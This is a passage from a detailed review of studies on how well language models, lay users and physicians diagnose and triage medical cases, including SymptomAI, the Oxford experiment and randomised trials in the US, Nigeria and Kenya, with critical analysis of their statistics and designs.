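Other researchers most often quote the 60-point drop from 94.9% to 34.5%, which probably exaggerates the harm done by involving people. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the reference list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer lists were more likely to succeed. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If each named condition independently had a 38.7% chance of being relevant, a person who named one would succeed 39% of the time, and a person who named five would succeed 91% of the time. Real guesses are not independent, so the true effect of list length is smaller, but a model that gives a long list when asked for all relevant conditions has a large advantage over a person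 who writes down one or two.

List length matters much less in the comparison with the control group, who filled in the same form. It does not affect disposition, where everyone chose one option. On disposition, the models alone scored about 12 points higher than the people using them, though even the models alone did not score very well.

The participants were not ill, so they could not check whether pressing on the stomach hurt, and they had to guess when a model's question went beyond the scenario. They also had less reason to try hard than someone with real chest pain. On the other hand, the scenario had already described the symptoms in clear sentences, while a frightened patient would have to find the words alone. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

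Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to rare diseases, because they used only ten scenarios, all of common conditions. The control group may also have had a small advantage, because the scenarios came from national guidelines, and an NHS web page on gallstones, for example, probably describes the condition in similar terms. But many people in Britain would use the NHS website anyway, so it is a fair comparator there. A chatbot might compare better in a country without a well-known public source.

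The study was well run in other respects. The researchers registered the design and analysis of the human experiment in advance, but added the tests of the models alone afterwards. They replaced 98 participants whose chatbot had failed to respond because of a technical fault. Another 101 people dropped out after starting a scenario, in similar numbers from each group. The significance tests treat each person's answers, of which there were at most two, as independent. Even a correlation of 0.2 between them would give a design effect of only 1.2, which is far too small to overturn the main result.

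All three models in the study date from 2024, which is a more serious limit on what it shows about chatbots now. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but do not know whether people using them would do better. A model that first asked whether the symptoms had started suddenly might well have helped the person who was told to lie down in a dark room. Google's study tested that idea on a large scale.

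### Fitbit users with their own symptoms

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a symptom-checking chatbot to Fitbit users in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model that was behind the company's best by the time the study ended. About 40,000 people enrolled without pay, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The app then asked them whether a healthcare provider had diagnosed their symptoms, and asked again two weeks later if they had not yet seen one. The researchers obtained a usable diagnosis for 1,228 people.

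The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of five interview styles, which differed only in the instructions to the model.

| Interview style | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|
| User-led | Keep to health topics and list possible diagnoses, with no direction on how to question the user |
| Fixed questions | Ask set questions on where the symptom is, when it began, how severe it is, what helps or worsens it, and existing risk factors, in no more than six turns |
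| Flexible questions | Collect the same kind of information, but phrase the questions freely and skip irrelevant ones |
| Free questions, running list | Choose any questions, and update the list of diagnoses at every turn |
| Free questions, final list | Choose any questions, and give the list only at the end |

The user-led style imitates an ordinary chatbot. If Anna asked it whether she had pulled a muscle, she could get an answer without mentioning her flight or the pill. The fixed questions about when the swelling began and about risk factors would at least give her a reason to mention them.

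The main accuracy test used the 517 conversations with a usable diagnosis that were available when the evaluation began. Three experienced family physicians assessed them in rotating roles. Two read the transcript, with the model's suggestions blacked out, and each listed five possible diagnoses. The third received their lists and the model's in random order and in the same format, and ranked them without knowing who had written which. The third physician then marked where the participant's reported diagnosis appeared on each list. Asking everyone for five diagnoses avoids the unequal list lengths of the AMIE actor study.

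The raters ranked the model's list first in 53.3% of cases, according to *SymptomAI*, Google's own summary of the study (Breda and Sunshine, 2026). Chance alone would give a third. The model's top-5 accuracy was also higher than the physicians', with an odds ratio of 2.56. This means that when only one of the two lists contained the reported diagnosis, it was the model's list about 72% of the time.

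### How much the questions helped

All four styles in which the model led the interview beat the user-led style. The two based on standard medical questions had a combined top-5 accuracy of 77.51%, compared with 72.07% for the two in which the model chose its own questions, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had hypothesised only that at least one style would beat the user-led one, and this clearly held. The weakest of the four comparisons, for free questions with a final list (*p* = 0.022), would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests (0.022 × 4 = 0.088), so the evidence for that style on its own is thin.

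Breda and colleagues report that the model-led interviews had "an average of 27.57% higher accuracy" but do not say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. The four model-led styles averaged about 75%. If the gain is relative, the user-led style scored about 59% (75 ÷ 1.2757), and having the model lead the interview added about 16 percentage points. If the gain is in percentage points, the user-led style scored about 47%. The wording fits a relative gain slightly better, and 16 points is the safer figure to quote. Either gain would be large for a change of instructions.

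Part of the gain may come from the output rather than the questions. The user-led instructions did not specifically require a list at the end of the chat, and some of those chats ended without one. A chat that mentions two possibilities is less likely to score a top-5 hit than one that lists five.

The way the researchers selected conversations may have biased the comparison in the other direction. They excluded conversations in which the user had written fewer than ten words in total, and then used Gemini to remove those it judged impossible to assess. Presumably more of these conversations, in which users said too little, came from the user-led style. If so, the real benefit of leading the interview is larger than the reported one. The exclusions also mean that SymptomAI's accuracy applies only to people who gave the model enough information to assess. Some of the nine Oxford users who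 never supplied the missing details might have been excluded by such a filter.

### The quality of the reported diagnoses

The reference diagnosis in this study is the one a participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. Nobody checked these reports against medical records, so any errors of memory remain. Some of the original diagnoses will also have been wrong. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of clinical encounters involve a diagnostic error.

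Some of these errors count against the model unfairly. One participant reported Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, but had at first typed little more than "Fatigue" and "Headache". A physician judged that the conversation contained too little information to support the diagnosis, and no doctor could have reached it from those messages alone.

Other errors may make the model look more accurate than it is. Participants who already had a diagnosis could report it straight after the chat, so some knew the answer before they began. Anna would describe her leg differently after the ultrasound, because she would know that the flight and the pill were important, and she might even use the word "clot". Breda and colleagues acknowledge that some people had years of experience with a chronic illness, which would make their descriptions unusually informative. The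 study would give a more reliable estimate for new symptoms if it reported separate results for people who received their diagnosis only after the chat.

Only 8.8% of the people who completed a conversation reported a usable diagnosis, and those who recovered without seeing a clinician had none to report. The researchers tried to predict who would report a diagnosis from age, sex, weight and type of illness, and did barely better than chance (a score of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that the people who reported a diagnosis were similar to the rest in these respects. Their cases may still have been easier for the model, but this can't be checked because the model's accuracy can't be measured for the rest.

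To look beyond the 517 cases, the team used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score all 1,228. Top-1 accuracy was 43.2% and top-5 accuracy was 72.6%. Top-5 accuracy ranged from 60% for hormonal, metabolic and kidney conditions to 90% for mental health conditions. It was 70% on the 105 cases of heart and circulation problems, the group that includes Anna's clot. These scores are probably a little high, because when the automatic grader and the physicians disagreed, the grader had usually accepted a match that the physicians rejected. The grader also came from the same family as the model under test, a practice McKinney and colleagues advise against.

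The researchers checked whether the results held beyond Fitbit users by testing the model on cases from 1,509 people in a general survey panel, and top-5 accuracy was 77.7%. (The paper's text swaps this figure with the 72.6%, but its tables agree with each other.) These people filled in a structured questionnaire about a past illness rather than talking to SymptomAI, and the researchers rearranged their answers to look like a chat. This is evidence that the model can diagnose from a complete description, but not that panel members would have given the same information in a real conversation.

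Fitbit data provide a check that does not depend on what people remembered. Among the 1,546 participants whose first suggested diagnosis was a respiratory infection, heart rate, sleep and other measurements had shifted in the days before the chat, compared with those of other participants. This suggests that many of them had an infection, but it can't show that the model named the right one, since many infections raise the heart rate.

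### Physicians who could only read

Breda and colleagues conclude that SymptomAI's "end-to-end real-world performance" is superior to that of board-certified clinicians, but the study's design does not support a claim that broad. The physicians read a conversation that the model had conducted rather than doing their own interviews. They could not ask a follow-up question, look at a rash or open a medical record, and they were told not to use any electronic tools. Physicians did better in Microsoft's test on hard cases when they could look things up, so this restriction may account for some of the gap.

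The researchers think that using transcripts has a subtle effect. Their main argument is that the model also did better than the physicians on conversations the physicians considered complete enough for a diagnosis. This makes it less likely that the physicians did worse only because information was missing. In the AMIE actor study, AMIE also produced better lists than the physicians, even from the physicians' own chats. Both results are evidence that models are better than generalist doctors at turning a written interview into a list of five diagnoses. Anna's doctor has other ways to reach a diagnosis, such as measuring her calf.

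Only three physicians took part. Each wrote lists for two-thirds of the conversations and judged the lists for the remaining third, so one physician's habits could have affected a large share of the results.

### The person's answer and the model's list

Nobody asked SymptomAI's users whether they understood what was wrong with them, so its results do not show that they did. The two studies differ in almost every way that affects the score.

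| | Oxford experiment | SymptomAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,298 paid adults in the UK | 13,917 unpaid Fitbit users in the US |
| Illness | Written scenarios, ten in all | Their own symptoms |
| Answer scored | What the participant wrote after the chat | The list the model produced |
| Length of the answer | 1.33 conditions on average | Up to five |
| Reference diagnosis | Any condition on four doctors' lists | What participants said a provider had told them |
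| Comparison group | People using search or other usual sources | Physicians reading the transcripts |
| User's choice of care | Scored on five levels | Not scored |

Breda and colleagues describe the Oxford result as a drop in the accuracy of AI diagnosis, from about 95% to 34.5%, once lay people relay the information. But the 34.5% is the accuracy of the participants' final answers. The closest Oxford equivalent to SymptomAI's 72.6% is how often the models named a relevant condition during the chat, which was 65.7% to 73.2%. The two studies' reference answers differ too much for this to count as a replication, but the studies contradict each other much less than their headline figures suggest.

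If SymptomAI had asked its users what they believed after the chat, their accuracy might have been well below 72.6%. The model listed the reported diagnosis first in 43% of cases and second to fifth in another 29%. In that 29%, users would have had to choose a lower suggestion over the model's first to be right. The Oxford participants chose poorly even among about two suggestions. Anna's list, with the clot third, would count as a top-5 hit even if she still believed she had pulled a muscle.

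SymptomAI partly tested whether newer models would fix this by giving the saved transcripts to later versions of Gemini, which produced only slightly better lists. A stronger model seems to gain little when the conversation is already over. The test could not show whether a newer model would have asked better questions, and it did not measure whether users would have understood its answers better.

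### Deciding where to go

*Nature Medicine*'s test of ChatGPT Health examined the choice of care without involving users. A randomised trial in Germany in March 2024 tested whether a model's advice changed what people would do. Each of the 600 participants read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Half then saw advice from ChatGPT and the other half saw advice from Ada, a symptom-checker app, and everyone chose again.

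| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor's appointment | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

ChatGPT did not change people's overall accuracy, but they became better at recognising emergencies and worse at recognising problems they could treat at home. Of those who saw ChatGPT's advice, 13% chose more urgent care than before and 4% chose less urgent care. The improvement on emergencies was not statistically significant, and the percentages are consistent with only about 22 answers per group, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a single accuracy figure summarises this trial poorly, because missing an emergency is much worse than making an unnecessary appointment.

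In this trial, the researchers entered the full description into ChatGPT themselves and showed everyone the reply. Participants could not leave out a symptom, but ChatGPT still did not improve their decisions overall, so incomplete messages can't be the whole explanation for the disappointing results with lay people. In interviews with 24 other people, some said that a long list of alarming possibilities confused them and that they would just see a doctor quickly. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty, and it would produce the worse decisions on self-care cases that the trial found.

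Ada's success doesn't mean that symptom-checker apps in general are better than language models, because the researchers chose Ada for its good results in earlier tests. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that the apps' accuracy on this kind of decision ranged from 11.5% to about 90%. The trial also used a version of ChatGPT from early 2024.

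### Trials still to report

A much larger trial in China has finished, but its results do not appear to have been published as of December 2026. According to its registration, copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults. Each read one of 48 short vignettes, listed up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care. They then repeated both tasks using either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine. The team also tested four models alone and 33 general physicians on the same vignettes.

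The design fixes several weaknesses of the Oxford experiment. It has almost five times as many cases, with 12 at each level of care, and about 66 people per case in each group. Participants rank up to three possible causes, which makes their answers easier to compare with a model's list. They also give a first guess, so researchers can see whether the tool changed their minds and in which direction.

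The trial's exclusion rule and late registration could still distort the result. The researchers excluded people who finished in less than 180 seconds in the search group, but in less than 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group. The longer minimum may have removed more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group, which would make the model look more helpful than it is. According to Syfrah (2025), another site that republishes registrations, the trial ran from April to July 2025 and the team first submitted its registration in November. Outsiders therefore cannot use the registration to confirm that the researchers chose their main outcomes, top-3 accuracy and the exact level of care, before they saw the data.

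DeepSeek's versions in that trial, v3 and r1, are also old. No large randomised trial of the public using a model released in 2026 seems to have reported results. One that builds on the Oxford findings is still recruiting. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes this trial, at Lahore University of Management Sciences, which compares a standard chat window with a new, structured interface designed to help users share their symptoms more completely and interpret the advice correctly. SymptomAI's interviews addressed only the incomplete sharing of symptoms.

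## Do doctors diagnose better with a model's help?

In the first widely cited randomised trial, physicians did hardly any better with a model than without one, even though they seem well placed to avoid the mistakes that lay people made in the Oxford experiment. Physicians know which details matter and can often recognise a poor suggestion.

### The first trial

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023 for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Just over half were fully trained, and the rest were still training in a specialty. All could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. These cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

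For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Blinded raters scored every part. In Anna's case, a physician would earn points for listing a clot, citing the flight as evidence for it and ordering an ultrasound.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. When they gave GPT-4 the same cases with their own prompt, its median score was 92%. This is based on only three runs of six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the physicians working without it is 2 to 30 points. GPT-4 was probably better than the physicians at this task, but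 the trial doesn't show by how much.

The score also covers more than diagnosis. The odds of an at least partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (interval 0.9 to 4.0), which is not statistically significant but does not rule out a large benefit. Some of the model's lead may come from filling in every box thoroughly, which a physician with ten minutes per case may not do.

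Goh and colleagues tested whether the physicians' level of training or previous experience with language models explained the small gain, and neither made a significant difference. Physicians who used language models more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points, but the confidence interval ran from −7 to 16, so experience may still matter. Failure to use the model doesn't explain the small gain, because all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used it.

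The researchers proposed other explanations but did not test them. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians wrote theirs during the test, so training in prompting might help. Ready-made prompts built into clinical software might also help, as might a chatbot that points out findings that don't fit the doctor's diagnosis.

### Trials that changed how doctors use the model

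Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025) followed up on these proposals with 70 physicians, using the same vignettes and scoring. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to act as a diagnostic partner, and a facilitator showed the physicians how to paste in the whole vignette. One group could see the model's analysis from the start. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted those answers in with the case. The model described where it agreed and disagreed with them, and the physicians could revise their answers.

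Physicians who consulted the model first scored 85%. Those who answered on their own first scored 75% before consulting it and 82% after, but part of that gain could come from taking a second look at the case. The difference between 85% and 75% is better evidence because it compares two randomised groups. The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section, and neither score was significantly different from those of the assisted physicians.

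The second opinion may not have been independent, either. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. A model that has already read "calf strain" in a doctor's notes on Anna may be less likely to suggest a different diagnosis.

Doctors can also do better with an ordinary ChatGPT account. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians answered questions about what to do next in five cases, such as how to follow up a lump in the lung that a scan had found by accident. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those with ordinary references, and led by 12.1 points on the questions about diagnosis. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The graders gave credit for correct points and took nothing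 off for wrong ones, so the researchers acknowledge that longer answers alone may have raised the score.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5, and harder cases. Its 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, completed 556 case evaluations. Participants in the AI group gave their own answers, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then change their answers. Top-3 accuracy was 57.5% in this group and 37.2% in the group without AI. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

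Before seeing any suggestions, participants in the AI group had a top-3 accuracy of 25.4%, about 12 points below the other group. They may have been weaker by chance or put less effort into a first answer they expected to revise. Their rise to 57.5% therefore probably overstates the benefit, and comparing the two groups is a better guide.

In 178 evaluations, the nephrologist was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The nephrologist corrected the answer in only 85 of them (48%). The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar result for an AI that reads chest X-rays, which is not a language model. The AI was more accurate than most of the 227 radiologists in a randomised study, but showing them its output did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight.

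Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But those 69 seem to include answers from doctors who saw a correct suggestion, because 69 is about a quarter of the AI group's evaluations, which matches the share that were correct at first. Wrong advice could therefore mislead doctors who were initially right much more often than 1 time in 69.

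### Help during the consultation

In all of these trials, someone else had already examined the patient and written up the case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had physicians collect the information themselves. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could not use any other diagnostic aid in any of the consultations.

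Adjusted top-3 accuracy was 74.6% with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). For the first diagnosis alone, accuracy was 57.0% with the assistant and 47.8% without it, and the difference was not significant. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

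The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of these (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error. Some of these doctors may have made the same error without the assistant, because doctors and models both tend to get difficult cases wrong. In the other consultations, the researchers ran the assistant without showing doctors its suggestions, and doctors still made the same mistake in 19 of the 47 consultations where it was wrong (40%). The difference between 57% and 40% could be due to chance, but it is large enough to be a concern.

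The benefit seemed to depend heavily on how hard the case was. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest. But the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unassisted doctors in the same study got wrong. With about three unassisted consultations per case, some cases will have looked hard only because those doctors happened to do badly, and the assisted doctors would have done better on them even without the assistant. Some of the 44 points must come from this. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

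### Why some trials found a benefit

| Trial | What doctors could use without the model | Score without the model | Score with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Usual references | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | Usual references | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | Usual references | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
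| Bentegeac and colleagues | No competing references | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | No references | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not significantly different from doctors |

The first three rows are scores for reasoning and the last two are top-3 accuracies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

The choice of model can't fully explain why the results differ, because the null result in the first row and the gains in the next two all involved GPT-4. The comparison group probably matters more, as it did in Microsoft's test on hard cases. The two largest gains in the table come from trials in which that group had no references. Case difficulty also matters, because a model can add little when doctors already know the answer, and both of those trials used cases chosen to be difficult.

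The effect of the workflow is harder to separate from other factors. Everett and colleagues made sure that the model received the whole case, and Bentegeac and colleagues showed its suggestion to every doctor in the AI group, so both avoided the problem of a busy physician asking GPT-4 a narrow question. Training may also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, in which physicians who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without it. However, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites another trial in which a model's wrong suggestions misled physicians with such training.

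The trials also conflict less than their headlines suggest. In the nephrology trial, the odds of a correct top-3 list were 2.8 times as high with AI. That ratio lies within the interval of 0.9 to 4.0 for the odds ratio for the final diagnosis in the first trial by Goh and colleagues. Their trial was probably too small to detect even a substantial effect on diagnosis. Sánchez describes it as the only randomised trial on open-ended diagnostic reasoning and concludes that AI has not improved such reasoning. With the later trials included, the evidence favours a modest benefit on written cases, usually smaller than the model's accuracy on its own would suggest.

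### Checking the patient as well as the notes

In a clinic, the model gets only what the health worker has noticed and typed. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's help under these conditions at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 660 patients and 21 community health workers, who have three years of training and often work where there is no doctor.

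Each health worker examined a patient and wrote a care plan, with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic then saw and treated the same patient without relying on either plan. Afterwards the physician judged both versions of the health worker's plan, which were unlabelled. A software error had kept the two versions in the same order during the first weeks, so the researchers used only the judgements about later patients.

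The model's comments led to many changes. Health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. They reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The physicians who had seen the patients found little improvement:

| Physician's judgement of the plan | Before the model's comments | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis was missing | 42.6% of plans | None |
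| A diagnosis was wrong or unnecessary | 18.6% | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| A medicine was missing | 38.3% | −2.5 points |
| Advice to the patient was missing | 41.1% | −2.2 points |
| Tests unlikely to be useful | 8 per 100 patients | +2.2 per 100 |

The study also used test results as a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients in relevant groups who had matching symptoms, whether or not a clinician had ordered them. The model's comments led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, a useful saving outside the malaria season, and one that would have been positive. In that case the model had advised confirming malaria with a positive test before treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The comments also led health workers to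 add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, but only one of each was positive. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these three conditions did not change significantly.

The laboratory results also show a weakness in using physicians as the standard, because a plan can move closer to the physician's without becoming more accurate. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had an abnormal result, and the physicians had not ordered a test for roughly nine in ten of them. The health workers had missed about the same share.

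Three academic physicians then read the notes for 59 of the patients and judged that the share of plans with an error fell by about 16 percentage points with the model's help. The on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients showed a drop of under 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose plans the model had prompted health workers to change. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term danger better, or the on-site physicians may have known that these patients had come about something else and were unlikely to take the pills. The data don't show which group was right. The 59 cases are also not typical, because the researchers deliberately picked ones with serious errors or large changes.

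The model made almost four suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones.

Incomplete notes explain part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. If a health worker had not asked Anna about travel, a better description would have helped, but someone would still have had to work out which of the model's four suggestions mattered.

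Because the health workers never treated anyone in this study, it could not measure whether patients got better.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, followed patients whose clinicians used a model. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background of the electronic record. Whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the history or the diagnosis, the model checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must read but can then ignore. In Anna's case, prescribing painkillers without asking about recent travel might well trigger a red signal.

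*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, which Penda had assigned at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes of 5,666 of these visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. The paper reports one diagnostic error averted for every 18.1 visits, which implies a fall of about 5.5 percentage points, from roughly 35% of visits to 29%.

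In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant. Only 39% of patients answered the call.

The raters saw only what clinicians had written, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, where better notes are especially hard to tell apart from better care. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, helped analyse it and chose the raters. Clinicians who received the tool's warnings at first resolved hardly more of the serious problems than colleagues who never saw one. The effect grew after Penda's managers introduced coaching and shared each clinician's results, so a clinic that only switched the tool on would probably see a smaller benefit.

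A randomised trial with different funding followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

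Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the controls. If patients at such clinics do worse for other reasons, the raw percentages make the tool look less effective than it is. Still, a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit.

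The control group may also have differed less from the AI group than the researchers intended. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some control officers may already have learned from weeks of AI Consult's warnings. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians using the tool came to trigger fewer red signals.

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits again preferred the notes from the AI group, whose diagnoses had 74% higher odds of a better rating. But the trial found no improvement in the decisions that researchers counted. Clinicians with AI Consult prescribed antibiotics correctly about as often as those without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% in the control group, but the difference was not significant.

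A panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It considered 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed 20% of the warnings, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. As with the nephrologists, much of the good advice had no effect.

Antibiotic costs were about $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, more than the roughly $0.04 it cost to run the model, although this leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system. The trial found no sign of harm, with 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the AI group and 17 in the control group, but these are too few events to assess rare dangers reliably.

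The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, headlines the better-rated decisions rather than the main outcome. It also quotes a caution that the findings may not apply in richer countries, where care is already better. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. The researchers considered enlarging the trial to look for modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions, but simulations suggested that this would require more than 100,000 patients.

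## Do ratings by patients and doctors agree with measured accuracy?

Asking people's opinions of a model's answers is much cheaper than following thousands of patients, as the Nairobi trial did, and many small user studies collect only opinions. These can be far too favourable, as the health workers' opinions were in the Nigerian study.

### Lay people and physicians rating the same answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three models briefly answer 30 questions posted on r/AskDocs, an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them, and the two groups rated different qualities.

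| Quality (average rating) | Raters | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Appropriate urgency | Physicians | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Logical consistency | Physicians | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
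| Trustworthiness | Lay people | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Clear steps to take | Lay people | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay people | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians rated ChatGPT well ahead of the other two models on accuracy, completeness, urgency and harm, while the lay participants trusted all three about equally. Afolabi and colleagues' conclusion that lay ratings barely separated the models is true of trust, but the lay participants saw a clear difference in how well they could tell from the answers what to do. On that measure they ranked the models in the same order as the physicians, and on ease of understanding they reversed the order.

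Nobody asked the lay participants whether the answers were accurate, so the study cannot show that they would have missed the differences the physicians saw. The physicians found almost no difference in logical consistency, which may be the closest of their scales to a measure of how trustworthy an answer sounds.

A better test is whether lay people placed more trust in a model's more accurate answers. The correlation between lay trust and physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.03 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 30 answers per model, the study could have missed a modest relationship for ChatGPT and Claude, but their low correlations give no reason to use trust as a substitute for accuracy.

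The physicians' accuracy ratings are also opinions, because the forum questions had no confirmed diagnoses. The researchers limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness score.

### Physicians' rankings compared with a benchmark

Unlike both of these groups, the 37 physicians who judged answers for *Do I Trust the AI?* saw reference answers. For each of the nine cases, six language models and three physicians (a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field) had questioned a simulated patient and then given a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The researchers rewrote all the analyses in a uniform style.

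Each judge sorted a case's nine analyses into good, medium and poor, ranked them, and scored each on seven qualities, such as the logic of the questioning and the accuracy of the diagnosis. The researchers estimated how much each quality contributed to the rankings and used these estimates as weights to calculate a "perceived capability" score for each model. They compared this score with the model's top-1 accuracy on DiagnosisArena.

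Physicians generally judged models with higher benchmark accuracy to be more capable, although the differences in perceived capability were smaller among the most accurate models. They ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 highest, slightly above the senior specialists. But six models are too few to establish the shape of the relationship between accuracy and perceived capability, and the benchmark used different cases from the ones the physicians judged.

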